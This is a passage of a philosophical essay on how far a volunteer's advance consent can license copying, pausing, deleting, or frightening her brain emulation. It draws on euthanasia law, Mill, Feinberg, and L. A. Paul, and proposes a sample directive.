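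Dutch courts have dealt with a case, described by Buijsen (2022) in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, in which a patient's written request for euthanasia conflicted with her resistance. The woman had Alzheimer's disease, and her mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still somewhat competent". In January 2015 she changed the timing to when she considered the time right, and added that it should happen at her request. She often told her family that she wanted to die, but not now. When a doctor at her nursing home asked her about it, she answered several times that things weren't that bad yet.

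In 2016 the doctor acted on the document. With the family's knowledge but not the woman's, she put a sedative in the woman's coffee to keep her from resisting. The woman, who was 74, drew back when the doctor inserted the drip, then woke during the procedure and tried to sit up. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), her son-in-law pushed her back down. The doctor then gave her the rest of the dose.

A review committee found that the two versions of the request contradicted each other, and that the doctor should have stopped when the woman resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning. Prosecutors also charged the doctor, in the first criminal case since the Dutch euthanasia law took effect in 2002. The trial court found that she had acted with due care. It reasoned that if the woman had wanted euthanasia only while she could still choose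 the moment herself, her document would have had no purpose.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) agreed with the trial court, and in a separate ruling cancelled the warning. A doctor may follow a written euthanasia request from someone who can no longer form or express a will because of advanced dementia. The request must specifically cover that situation, but the doctor can use other evidence of the patient's intentions to interpret its wording. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Her words or behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one she described. Buijsen explains that doctors need not automatically treat what she says after losing capacity as a withdrawal. They may also sedate her before euthanasia if she might react unpredictably.

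Buijsen thinks the court argued its case badly, though it may have reached the right interpretation. The law applies to patients who can no longer express their will, which, read literally, describes only someone in a deep coma. A woman who says "not now" is at least expressing something. He also criticises the judges for ignoring human rights treaties, which require states to protect vulnerable people from a death they have not freely chosen. Such cases are rare. Dutch doctors reported 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, and relied on a written directive in only 14.

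Canada gives more weight to resistance. The Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)* (2021) lets some patients waive the requirement to consent again immediately before a doctor or nurse gives them a lethal drug. The patient's natural death must be reasonably foreseeable, and she must already have met all the other requirements. She agrees in writing to a date, knowing that she may lose capacity before then. If she loses it, the doctor or nurse may go ahead unless she shows refusal or resistance "by words, sounds or gestures". Involuntary responses to contact, such as flinching at a needle, do not count as refusal or resistance. Once she has refused or resisted, nobody may end her life on the basis of her earlier consent.

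It can be hard to tell a flinch from a refusal. The CMPA, which gives Canadian doctors legal advice, notes that the law does not define which sounds or gestures count as a refusal, so doctors must judge each case. In a Canadian Senate debate, one senator objected that the distinction was highly subjective and wanted the law to err on the side of caution.

Since 30 October 2024, Quebec has accepted requests for medical aid in dying made much further ahead. CTV News' *Quebec to authorize advance requests for medical assistance in dying* (2024) reported that the province would not wait for the federal criminal law to change. A patient must already have been diagnosed with an incurable illness that leads to incapacity, such as Alzheimer's disease. The Government of Québec's *Advance request for medical aid in dying* specifies that nobody may make a request in case they are diagnosed later. The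 patient describes the symptoms that will count as her consent once she is incapable. Later, two professionals must agree that she has those symptoms and appears to be suffering unbearably.

In Quebec, only a capable patient can formally withdraw an advance request for medical aid in dying, using a form that a professional countersigns. But the province's act, the Québec Official Publisher's *End-of-Life Care* (2014), requires staff to respect any refusal, even from a patient who is no longer capable of signing the form, and then to remove her request from the register. If her illness makes her resist care in general, the professional must rule out that she is refusing aid in dying, and record the reasons.

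The federal government now wants to allow something similar. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) announces a bill under which patients could make advance requests after a diagnosis. They would still have to be suffering intolerably at the time of death, even if they met every condition in their request. Each province would decide whether to take part, and Magennis and Carlson's *Bill C-41 and Advance Requests for MAiD* (2026) lists Alberta and Saskatchewan as provinces that will not.

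Suppose a damaged run of Ines forgets everything it hears but says "no" whenever a technician approaches. By analogy with the Canadian waiver, the "no" would permanently end the permission unless it was only an involuntary response. Under a rule like Quebec's, someone would have to rule out that the word was a refusal before going ahead. Under the Dutch ruling, the laboratory could treat the word as a symptom, although the word might still show that the run's condition was not the one Ines had in mind.

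None of these rules would help the laboratory overrule a lucid run. Canada's 2021 act lets a patient waive the final request for her consent but not the effect of resisting, which Ines tries to waive in her fifth permission. All three rules also require the patient to be suffering already, whereas an experiment on fear would create the suffering.

### Freedom to give up freedom

Some consent is valid only at the time of the act. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2018) requires consent to sexual activity to be present when the activity takes place, so someone who agreed earlier can still refuse.

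John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against irrevocable consent in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should generally let adults do as they like in matters that concern only themselves, but should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. Society leaves people's choices alone out of respect for their freedom, and someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that freedom in a single act. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone should be "free not to be free". He thought the point applied well beyond slavery, and that perhaps every contract not about money should leave people some liberty to withdraw.

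Ines's fifth permission resembles the slave's contract because it covers almost anything and never expires. If the emulation is Ines, she has given up her freedom in the way Mill objected to, and if it is someone else, she has given away another person's freedom. Mill's argument applies less clearly to deletion. Death also ends all future freedom, but a dead person has no later wishes to override, while a slave may later want to leave. A run that still agrees when the technician is about to delete it is more like a patient who chooses to die.

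The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed with Mill in *Harm to Self* (1986). He thought of personal autonomy as a kind of sovereignty, which includes the right to give up one's freedom. On this view, Mill confuses respecting people's choices with making sure they have plenty of choices later. But Feinberg still thought the state could refuse to enforce slavery contracts. He argued that the more dangerous and irrevocable a choice is, the surer other people need to be that it is voluntary, and that any procedure for checking this would be expensive and fallible.

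Ines would probably fail such a check. She signed because she expected nobody to feel anything, so she never made a considered choice to be hurt. A different volunteer might pass, such as one who rejects IIT, expects to wake up in the server and wants to suffer for science with no way out. But people are sovereign only over themselves, so even this volunteer could bind the emulation only if the two were the same person.

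Soldiers are a difficult case for Mill because they enlist as competent adults, and an army can imprison them if they walk out. Some bioethicists, including Eric Chwang in 2008, have argued that research participants should likewise be able to waive the right to withdraw. Others have proposed a waiver for patients who receive animal organs, because they might need lifelong monitoring in case they catch an animal virus and pass it on. The Declaration of Helsinki's right to withdraw makes no exception for such waivers.

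These exceptions depend on the harm that leaving could do to other people. A soldier who deserts may put the rest of the unit in danger, and an infected patient who stops attending check-ups could start an epidemic. If a run of Ines leaves an experiment, the laboratory only loses some data. A run is also unusually easy to stop, because a technician can pause it at any moment, whereas a surgeon cannot safely walk away halfway through a transplant.

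### Scanning only willing people

The laboratory might hope to avoid the problem by scanning only people who don't mind what will happen. The economist Robin Hanson expects a similar selection to occur without anyone planning it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he predicts an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work, and most are copies of fewer than a thousand people. Competition would favour people who work hard and are comfortable being one copy among many. Emulations would often make copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Hanson thinks they might see ending as more like forgetting an afternoon than dying, because another copy would carry on. Nobody would have to force reluctant people to take part, but they would have few copies.

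Carl Shulman describes a stronger version of this pressure in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). If a group of copies cared more about a shared aim than about their own survival, they could delete a tired copy and start a fresh one whenever that was more productive. They could also keep resetting to saved states whose loyalty they had tested, so that their values had little time to drift. Such groups might outcompete emulations that refused to be deleted. Shulman thinks this could make global cooperation easier, but also that well-coordinated groups might override human values.

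These predictions about competition do not settle what anyone may do to an emulation, but they suggest that some runs might sincerely accept deletion. Deleting those runs would not override their wishes, and the laboratory would not need the fifth permission to do it. If it has chosen its volunteers well, it can let any run leave, because hardly any will want to. A laboratory that insists on an irrevocable directive presumably expects some refusals. Even if each of 4,000 runs had only a 1 percent chance of refusing, about forty would probably refuse.

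Ines would be a poor choice for such a laboratory. If it recruits people who are confident in IIT, it will get people who expect the emulation to feel almost nothing, which is different from being willing to suffer. The emulation may also lose that confidence, since if it were certain of its own experience, it would have reason to doubt IIT.

### Selecting and designing

Engineers might also create willingness instead of looking for it. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious machine whose designers make it want to die on a scientific mission into the sun. Schwitzgebel and Garza object that the designers have created someone who deserves as much moral consideration as a human being but does not value its own life accordingly. They think designers should give such beings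 a proper sense of their own worth and the freedom to explore other values.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended designing robots that want to serve people. Humans don't choose where their basic desires come from either, and getting them from an engineer is not obviously worse than getting them from genes and upbringing. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that designed desires are never authentic, but a weaker one to Schwitzgebel and Garza's worry that the designer benefits from making a being that cares too little about itself.

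Selection seems more innocent because the volunteer's values developed before the laboratory had any use for them. An army may recruit calm people to defuse bombs, but it would be sinister to drug nervous recruits until they no longer cared whether they lived. But repeated selection can amount to design. Dog breeders only choose which animals to mate, yet over many generations they have produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. A laboratory could choose the most compliant of 10,000 volunteers, scan him on his most compliant day, and keep the most compliant of a thousand slightly altered versions of the emulation. If it repeated the last step often enough, it could end up with something like Sun Probe without writing a desire into the software.

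*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) combines selection and design in its story of Emma, who is made from scans of eager volunteers. The company adjusts her until she deeply holds the values it wants and they feel authentic to her, and it also gives her an aversion to reflecting on her values. The volunteers' eagerness is not evidence that Emma is willing, since she is not any of them. Her sincerity is only weak evidence, because the company kept adjusting her until she was sincere.

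Whether an emulation can examine its willingness and give it up matters more than whether a laboratory selected or designed it. Emma can't easily do this, while an unaltered emulation of a thoughtful volunteer probably could. But selection alone does not guarantee the self-respect that Schwitzgebel and Garza ask for. A depressed man might volunteer for deletion because he thinks his life is worth nothing, and his emulation would wake up thinking the same. The laboratory should turn him down even though nobody designed him to think so.

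## Whether people can foresee what they would want as an emulation

A volunteer who respects herself and has thought carefully about uploading could still be wrong about what she will want afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some of the largest choices in life have this problem. Her 2014 book opens with an offer to become a vampire. Nobody can sensibly evaluate the offer by imagining life as a vampire, because nobody knows what it is like before becoming one.

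### Paul's challenge to informed choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways in which Paul thinks an experience can be transformative. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a fruit that some people compare to dead rats. That comparison is not enough to tell someone who has never eaten durian how it tastes or whether she will like it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences and goals. Paul's main example of an experience that is transformative in both ways is having a first child.

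In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A woman deciding whether to have her first child may be unable to assign a value to having one, since much of that value depends on what being a parent is like. Her preferences may also change afterwards, and it is unclear whether the old or the new ones should count. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul accepts that people can rationally decide to have children. Paul denies only that someone who has never had a child can do so by imagining what it would be like and choosing on that basis.

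Many philosophers think this exaggerates our ignorance. Someone who has brought up a much younger brother knows something about being a parent, and a person with a good imagination might be able to imagine parenthood after an evening's babysitting. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa describe a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. They argue that it is rational to look without knowing what the experience is like. Paul answers that someone who looks for this reason isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like. She also thinks that when a choice is this personal, people should judge for themselves how good each outcome would be instead of relying on other people's judgments.

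### Whether becoming an emulation fits

Ines never tried to imagine being an emulation, because she thought it would very probably have no experiences. If she had been certain of that, Paul's problem would not have arisen, since she could have valued the emulation's experience at zero.

But she gives a 0.115 probability that the emulation would feel much as she would. The expected value is 0.115v, where v is the value of what it would feel in that case. She has never considered v, and her confidence in IIT helps her estimate only the probability. If she scored a dull afternoon at −10 and three days of terror at −1,000, the expected values would be −1.15 and −115.

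In one respect, being an emulation should be easier to imagine than being a vampire. Ines worries that the emulation might have experience like hers, and if it does, its fear would feel like the fear she already knows. She knows much less about what it would be like to be paused without warning, or to meet thirty-nine other people who remember her wedding. Paul's argument therefore casts more doubt on her permission to pause and copy the emulation than on her permission to frighten it, since she can't say she had no idea what terror was like.

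The emulation would not be personally transformed when it woke, either. Parents' priorities change as they look after a child, but a faithful emulation starts with the same priorities Ines had when the laboratory scanned her.

Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. A functionalist might volunteer out of such curiosity, but Ines expected there to be nothing to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that curiosity also seems a poor reason for a choice that greatly affects somebody else, such as a child. This objection applies to the functionalist too if the emulation is somebody else.

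### What people think of uploading beforehand

Nobody can yet compare volunteers' expectations with their emulations' opinions. The nearest evidence is about what people think of uploading in fiction. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), an online sample of 1,007 people read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his brain cells one by one and copy the brain's functions to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

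Participants rated the morality of what he did on nine items, which the team averaged into a score from 1 to 7. People who believed nothing survives death gave an average score of 4.58, those who were unsure gave 4.21, and believers in some kind of afterlife gave 3.91. People who felt their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things approved slightly less. The correlation was −0.19, so this feeling accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in approval. The analysis was exploratory and can't show that any of these beliefs caused the approval or disapproval.

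The participants were judging a stranger's decision to upload, so their answers don't show whether they would upload themselves, let alone whether they would be glad afterwards. Nor did they rate what a laboratory might do to him later. In the story, the scientist wakes up in the computer, and whether that would happen is the question Ines is least able to settle. Laakasuo and colleagues had his body die so that readers would not think about two copies of one mind. At most, the study suggests that people's views of uploading are associated with their views about souls and death. An emulation would start with the same views as its original, but it would also have new evidence about whether waking up in a computer is possible.

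### How often patients change their minds

There is much more evidence about end-of-life wishes. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked a total of 5,711 patients at least twice about their goals, the treatments they wanted or where they wanted to die. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their answers.

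That figure probably overstates how changeable people are. The review counted a patient as unstable after a single change, even if she later changed back, and used the highest estimate when a study gave several. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. More rounds give people more chances to differ from their first answer, but earlier reviews relied on studies with only two rounds close together, so they could easily have missed changes.

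Some wishes are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* describes a 24-week study that began with 82 frail older people. Only 61 percent kept the same view of the importance of extending their lives, while at least 80 percent kept their view of each of five other aims, such as being comfortable and staying independent. A directive that described Ines's broad aims might therefore stay accurate for longer than one that listed permissions. However, Murali and colleagues found no sign across their 25 studies that general goals were more stable than specific preferences.

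In several of the reviewed studies, changes were associated with depression, hopelessness, a recent stay in hospital or a poor understanding of the illness. This matters for choosing the day of a scan. If Ines is unusually gloomy when she is scanned, every run of her emulation will start in that mood, whereas a patient who feels low when she fills in a form may feel better within days.

### Imagining a disability and living with one

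Other studies have measured the error Dresser describes, in which people overestimate how much illness would reduce their well-being. In *Subjective well-being and valuation of future health states*, Walasek, Brown and Ovens (2019) asked 594 people online how various kinds of ill health would affect satisfaction with life, and analysed 447 of the responses. Participants expected the worst level of mental health to lower satisfaction by about 71 points out of 100. In an earlier analysis of a British household survey, people in that state were only 14.5 points less satisfied. Asking participants to think about themselves in their late sixties, or about an average person, did not remove the error.

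This compares one group's predictions with another group's experience. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, avoided the problem by using a German survey of the same people every year. About a thousand of them had recently become disabled. On a scale from 0 to 10, they expected to be 0.49 points less satisfied in five years than they had been well before the disability. They were actually 0.29 points less satisfied, so they had not fully recovered. Their predictions were too pessimistic by only 0.2 points, and this error was significant only at the 10 percent level.

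These people may have made smaller errors partly because they made their forecasts after becoming disabled. If so, an emulation that has been awake for a week could be a better judge of its next five years than Ines was before the scan.

The most striking case is locked-in syndrome, in which a person is fully conscious but can move almost nothing except the eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave enough information to analyse. These 65 rated their lives from −5, as bad as the worst time they had ever known, to +5, as good as the best time before the illness. Forty-seven of them (72 percent) rated theirs at zero or above, which the team counted as happy. Four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

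The patients who did not reply may have been the unhappiest, and those who gave incomplete answers were in more pain. If everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, the happy share would fall to 47 out of 168, or 28 percent. Patients also needed a helper to write down their answers, which may have discouraged complaints. Patients who had been locked in longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died sooner.

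In *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues*, 56 percent of 3,332 people at conferences said that they would not want to be kept alive with locked-in syndrome. They would not necessarily change their minds if they developed it, since 58 percent of the French patients did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped, including about half of the happy ones. Happy people can evidently still not want doctors to prolong their lives, so a laboratory should not infer from an emulation's good mood that it wants to keep running.

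Individuals also differ enormously from the average. Graham (2020), in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, contrasts Tony Nicklinson, who called his locked-in life "a living nightmare" and went to court for the right to die, with Kevin Weller, who wished to live as long as possible. Graham also notes that such patients talk mostly about daily frustrations and pleasures, and much less about the story of their lives. Ines's emulation might similarly come to care less about epilepsy research than about whether it has a pleasant room and someone to talk to.

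### What carries over

These studies follow living people who have had time to get used to changes in their bodies. They mostly show that people are too pessimistic about a future condition, so the usual danger is that a patient refuses treatment she would later have welcomed. Ines made no such pessimistic forecast, and the danger in her case is that the emulation will hate what she permitted.

The evidence is most relevant to deletion. An emulation might at first share Ines's dislike of living for centuries but find after a year that its life was worth continuing, as many locked-in patients do.

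The same evidence of adaptation does not justify frightening experiments. People adapt to conditions that stay roughly the same, but a laboratory can vary an experiment whenever the emulation starts to get used to it. Even if the emulation did adapt, that would not excuse the experiment, just as a kidnapper is not excused because most captives would get used to captivity.

### What could change on the first morning

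The emulation could disagree with Ines before it had adapted to anything. She had known that there would be an emulation, but it would learn something new as soon as it found out that it was the emulation. Philosophers call this self-locating knowledge. A passenger may think it fair that whoever is in seat 14C has to leave an overbooked plane, then change her mind when she sees that number on her own ticket, even though her values have not changed.

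The emulation would also find that the directive was about what other people could do to it. People's answers can differ greatly depending on whether they are thinking of themselves or of someone else. In the European survey, 75 percent opposed withdrawing treatment from locked-in patients, although most would not want to be kept alive themselves. *Ethics of life-sustaining treatment in locked-in syndrome (2020)*, a Chinese survey, found no such split, and 59 percent of its respondents would want to be kept alive. The difference may therefore depend on culture. If the emulation was certain of its own experience, it might also immediately lose confidence in IIT, as Twin Tononi probably would.

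Ines could have foreseen much of this, because it follows from values she already has. She only needed to ask what she would say if she woke up and the directive was about her. She didn't ask because she believed nobody would wake up, so her failure came more from a possibly mistaken belief than from the limits of imagination.

### What takes longer

Other changes would appear only after weeks or years of running. The emulation might make friends among the technicians, stop missing its body, lose interest in the research or come to resent Ines for signing. She has little chance of predicting which of these will happen, and they depend on how the laboratory treats the emulation. If the laboratory restarted it from the scan every evening, forty one-day runs would not give it forty days to adjust, because each run would begin without any memory of the earlier ones.

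Bruno and colleagues think that patients who have recently become locked in and ask to die should first have time to reach a settled view of their lives, which may take up to a year. A laboratory might want to delay granting a new emulation's request for deletion for the same reason. It would have to keep the emulation running in decent conditions, because no time would pass for the emulation if it were paused. The delay would be hard to justify if experiments continued in the meantime.

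Emulation offers a source of information that prospective parents lack, which is an earlier run of the same person. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that even good statistics about other people's experiences may mislead someone who differs from them in a way she hasn't noticed. An earlier run of Ines would have started with exactly her values and memories. If she survived the scan, she could talk to that run before deciding whether to allow another. After a destructive scan, the laboratory could pass that run's account on to later ones. But a first run that had spent a comfortable month chatting with technicians could not tell anyone much about what the fear experiments would be like.

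## What prior consent can license for each kind of act

Ines put four permissions into one document, although they carry very different risks. If a laboratory duplicates her scan by mistake, it can erase the duplicate, but it can't undo the terror it mistakenly causes somebody.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that researchers judge their treatment of an emulated animal by analogy with the real one. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, they should assume that pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel too. He is similarly cautious about emulated people, because wronging somebody by mistake is worse than treating a mere program too well. For Ines's emulation, that means asking what researchers could do to a biological person who had signed the same form. The analogy has limits, since nobody can duplicate a biological person, or pause her and restart her a year later.

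### Copying

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology expert, is on the board of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which stores people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope of reviving them. In Cryonics magazine (2018), he points out that an emulation stored on a DVD cannot feel pain, so the worry begins when a computer runs it. Functionalists and supporters of IIT can agree that a stored emulation cannot feel pain, so Ines can license copies of her stored scan whichever of them is right, as long as the laboratory protects other people's secrets. Merkle would also make a backup before any risky procedure, if the patient would want one.

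The main danger is theft. Gizmodo raises the possibility that people could illegally copy digital minds and share them, and a laboratory can't recall a copy it has lost. Saved states of a run need separate permission because they contain memories that Ines never had.

Starting another run of an emulation may create a new person. Merkle thinks researchers may run an emulation made from a living volunteer's brain data if the volunteer gives informed consent, emulated primates have stayed stable for a long time, and the researchers respect the emulation's rights. But he rejects experimentally reviving a volunteer whose brain was poorly preserved, partly because the person who woke might be a different person who never consented.

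That objection seems to apply to the living volunteer's emulation too. The more important difference is probably the risk, since a good scan and a tested method are less likely to produce someone in distress. If so, the quality of the scan matters more than Ines's signature. Someone who thinks the emulation must consent for itself could also accept a careful first run, since nobody can consent to being created. The laboratory can reverse the decision only by pausing or deleting the run, so it should start no more runs than it can look after.

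### Pausing

People already accept something like a short pause. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes an operation in which doctors cool a patient's brain to 10°C, where its neurons no longer communicate, and stop the blood flow for about an hour. Few people would say that this wrongs a patient who has agreed to it. Ines's permission could similarly cover a brief maintenance pause while a run cannot yet answer. Once the run can answer, the laboratory should ask it before pausing it, or at least give it notice in an emergency.

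A paused emulation mainly loses time with other people, and resuming it can't bring back events it missed, such as a funeral. Gizmodo asks whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can take part in ordinary society. Running it slowly has much the same effect as pausing it often. If it ran 65 times slower than real time, a conversation that lasted an hour for the emulation would take a technician nearly three days.

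Indefinite storage is much more serious. Sandberg argues that storing an emulation and never restarting it has the same result as deleting it. Ines let the laboratory pause a run for as long as it liked, so the laboratory could end a life without ever deciding to. Merkle suggests that an emulation that breaks down after weeks or months could be stored, as Alcor's patients are, until better technology can restore its mental health. That would be for the emulation's own good, but storing it because it refused an experiment would not. Ines could authorise Merkle's kind of storage for a run that was too confused to decide, but someone would need the money and the duty to check whether a repair had become possible.

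### Deletion

Sandberg once switched off his office computer and realised that he had deleted a neural network. He told Live Science that the network was simpler than the metabolic networks of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

Ines has the most authority over a scan that nobody has run. Under all three views, she may have it destroyed, because no emulation has woken up and formed wishes of its own. She might lose a chance to survive as the emulation, but she can turn that down, just as patients can turn down treatment that would prolong their lives.

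It is harder to say whether consent can license erasing a branch that has a recent backup. Merkle would allow a laboratory to erase a run that fails within seconds or minutes, especially if it was suffering, and keep the original data, provided the volunteer had agreed to this and to the time limits in advance. This resembles forgetting a few minutes if identity consists mainly in memories, but it is a death if, as Cerullo and Wiley think, every branch equally continues the volunteer's identity but is distinct from the others once they split. Pausing the run would stop the suffering just as quickly and leave time to settle the question, so the laboratory has little reason to erase it right away.

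*From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as an ethical problem. Engineers might build 200 versions of Ines and keep the one most like her. They could compare some features as data, without running any of the versions. But *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) also proposes testing an emulated person's skills in many areas, which requires running a version. A rejected version that passed most of the tests could probably say whether it minded being deleted, so Ines's permission would not be enough to justify deleting it.

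Sandberg expects that people might write advance directives for their emulations. He thinks these would be much like ordinary ones, except that switching off an emulation is less troubling because someone can switch it on again. He is less sure about a directive to end any emulation whose personality has subtly changed, since that emulation might have a right to life and prefer its new personality. Deleting the last copy is irreversible, so if the emulation has claims and can decide, only its own settled request could license the deletion.

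### Experiments

Much research doesn't require running an emulation. To test how well a preservation method works, Merkle would build one emulation from recordings of the living brain and another from a scan of the preserved brain, then compare them without running either. He calls the percentage match "revival fidelity". Ines's epilepsy researchers could also study the wiring recorded in her scan without running anything, and she can consent to this on any of the views.

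Observing a run is more intrusive than it sounds, because researchers could record every simulated nerve impulse without the run noticing. The run can't object to recording it doesn't know about, and researchers can't unlearn what they find. Ines can consent to researchers examining her own memories, but not to their examining what the run thinks about a technician a month later.

Harmless tests, such as naming pictures or remembering a list of words, are the easiest experiments to justify. The laboratory needs a few of them to find out whether a new run is lucid. Ines's permission can reasonably cover the minutes this takes, and after that the laboratory can ask the run itself for permission.

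A laboratory could alter the emulation's mind without meaning to. Linssen and Koene explain that halving a simulation's time step typically doubles the computation, and that storing numbers less precisely saves memory and power. They also warn that leaving out synapses could erase or distort memories. A company trying to reduce its electricity bill could therefore change the emulation as much as a researcher trying to edit it. The emulation could object before the change, but might no longer want to afterwards. The company could restore an earlier saved state, but that would mean ending the altered run, which might be content as it was.

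Nobody can undo pain, even by deleting the memory of it. The emulation might also have no time to object. If it ran a thousand times faster than real time, a technician who took ten seconds to reach the stop button would leave it in pain for nearly three hours. The emulation would need its own way to stop the experiment. Ines's prior consent could license a painful experiment if nobody is there to be wronged, but on her own illustrative figures there is a 0.29 chance that somebody is.

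The table assumes an ordinary server and a directive that clearly covers each act. "Enough" means Ines's prior permission licenses the act, as long as the act doesn't expose other people's secrets.

| Act | If the emulation has no claims | If Ines may decide for a later self | If the emulation must consent for itself | Who could be harmed, and can anyone undo it? | Could the emulation object in time? |
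|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duplicate the stored scan** | Enough | Enough | Enough | Ines and people whose secrets it contains; the laboratory can erase its own duplicates but not stolen ones | No run is involved |
| **Start another run** | Enough | Enough | A guardian decides | The new run; only by pausing or deleting it | Only after it starts |
| **Pause briefly** | Enough | Enough until the run can answer | Needs the run's agreement, except in an emergency | The run, which misses events; mostly, by resuming | Yes, if it gets notice |
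| **Store indefinitely** | Enough | Enough only if the run cannot decide | Needs the run's agreement, or a guardian's if it cannot decide | The run; yes, while the data survive | Only before it stops |
| **Delete a scan never run** | Enough | Enough | Enough | Ines, if she would have survived as the emulation; no | No run is involved |
| **Delete a branch with a recent backup** | Enough | Enough only if the branch cannot decide | Needs the branch's agreement, or a guardian's if it cannot decide | The branch; no, since the backup lacks its latest experiences | Only if it runs long enough to answer |
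| **Delete the last copy of an emulation that has run** | Enough | Enough only if it cannot decide | Needs its own settled request, or a guardian's decision if it cannot decide | The emulation; no | Yes, if someone asks while it is running |
| **Observe a run** | Enough | Enough until the run can answer | Needs the run's agreement | The run and people it knows; nobody can unlearn a secret | Only if someone tells it |
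| **Give harmless tests** | Enough | Enough until the run can answer | Needs the run's agreement once it is lucid | The run, slightly; there is little to undo | Yes |
| **Alter the mind** | Enough | Enough only for repairs to a run that cannot decide | Needs the run's agreement, or a guardian acting for its benefit | The run; partly, by restoring a saved state | Before the change, but perhaps not after |
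| **Cause pain or fear** | Enough | Not if a lucid run refuses, and doubtful even for a damaged one | Needs the run's agreement, which it can withdraw | The run; no | Only if it can stop the experiment quickly |

### A more careful directive

Suppose Ines drafts a new directive with a lawyer. She still thinks IIT is probably right and still wants to help people with epilepsy. The directive might contain eight clauses, though nobody would like all of them.

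1. "Run my emulation only on a conventional digital computer, at the precision in the attached specification. Ask again before changing either." This serves the view that nobody is there, because IIT might imply something quite different about brain-like hardware. A functionalist would accept the limit on precision but deny that the kind of machine settles whether the emulation can suffer. The specification could name some of the standard tests that Linssen and Koene recommend.

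2. "I am signing because I think it unlikely that anything in this machine can suffer. Do not try to frighten or hurt the emulation unless an independent panel puts the chance of suffering below 1 percent." This serves someone who accepts IIT but admits that she could be wrong. A more confident supporter would not want a panel of functionalists to block harmless research. Someone who thinks the emulation must consent for itself would say that no panel can do so on its behalf.

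3. "You may make backups of my scan. Never start more runs than you have set aside money to look after." This protects the runs and serves the view that they have claims of their own. Anyone certain that they are only software would consider the money wasted, as would a company that wanted 4,000 of them to answer telephones.

4. "My permission ends after ten years, if the scan changes hands, if you want to use it for anything except epilepsy research, or if I withdraw it. It stops applying to any run that can answer for itself." This gives Ines authority over a later self only while that self cannot decide. Someone who wanted a self-binding directive would strike out the last sentence.

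5. "As soon as a run is lucid, tell it that it is an emulation, whether I am alive, whether I have changed my mind and what earlier runs said. Then ask whether it will take part. Silence is not a yes." This serves the view that the emulation must consent for itself. A supporter of IIT might see no point in asking a server, but could hardly complain about the cost.

6. "An independent representative, whom the laboratory does not employ, must be able to speak to every run and stop any experiment. Follow my wishes about the scan, but put a run's interests first if it cannot decide." This combines Ines's authority over the scan with the rule for guardians in Rothblatt's essay for IEET. Someone who agreed with Dworkin might want Ines's wishes to count for more with a damaged run.

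7. "If a run refuses, stop, and do not restart it from an earlier state to get a different answer. Keep it running in decent conditions unless it asks you not to. If it cannot speak, treat resistance as a refusal unless it is clearly involuntary." This also serves the view that the emulation must consent for itself, and its last sentence borrows from Canada's waiver for assisted dying. A laboratory confident in IIT would object to paying for a program that does no work.

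8. "Destroy the scan if nobody has run it within thirty years. If a run breaks down before it is lucid, pause it and look for a repair. Never delete the last copy of a run that has been lucid unless it asks you to. Give my representative 90 days' notice before deleting anything." This serves Ines's authority over the scan and a run's authority over itself. Someone who thinks the original may decide for every later self would want her to be able to order more deletions.

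The role of representative may need to continue after everyone who knew Ines has died. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* describes a similar problem with trusts that hold cryonics customers' money until the customers are revived. One adviser is working with Alcor on committees that would take over when a trust's original protector dies and would appoint new members after a set number of years. Ines could set up the same arrangement, with some of the money reserved for runs that refuse to work.

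### What cryonics members already write

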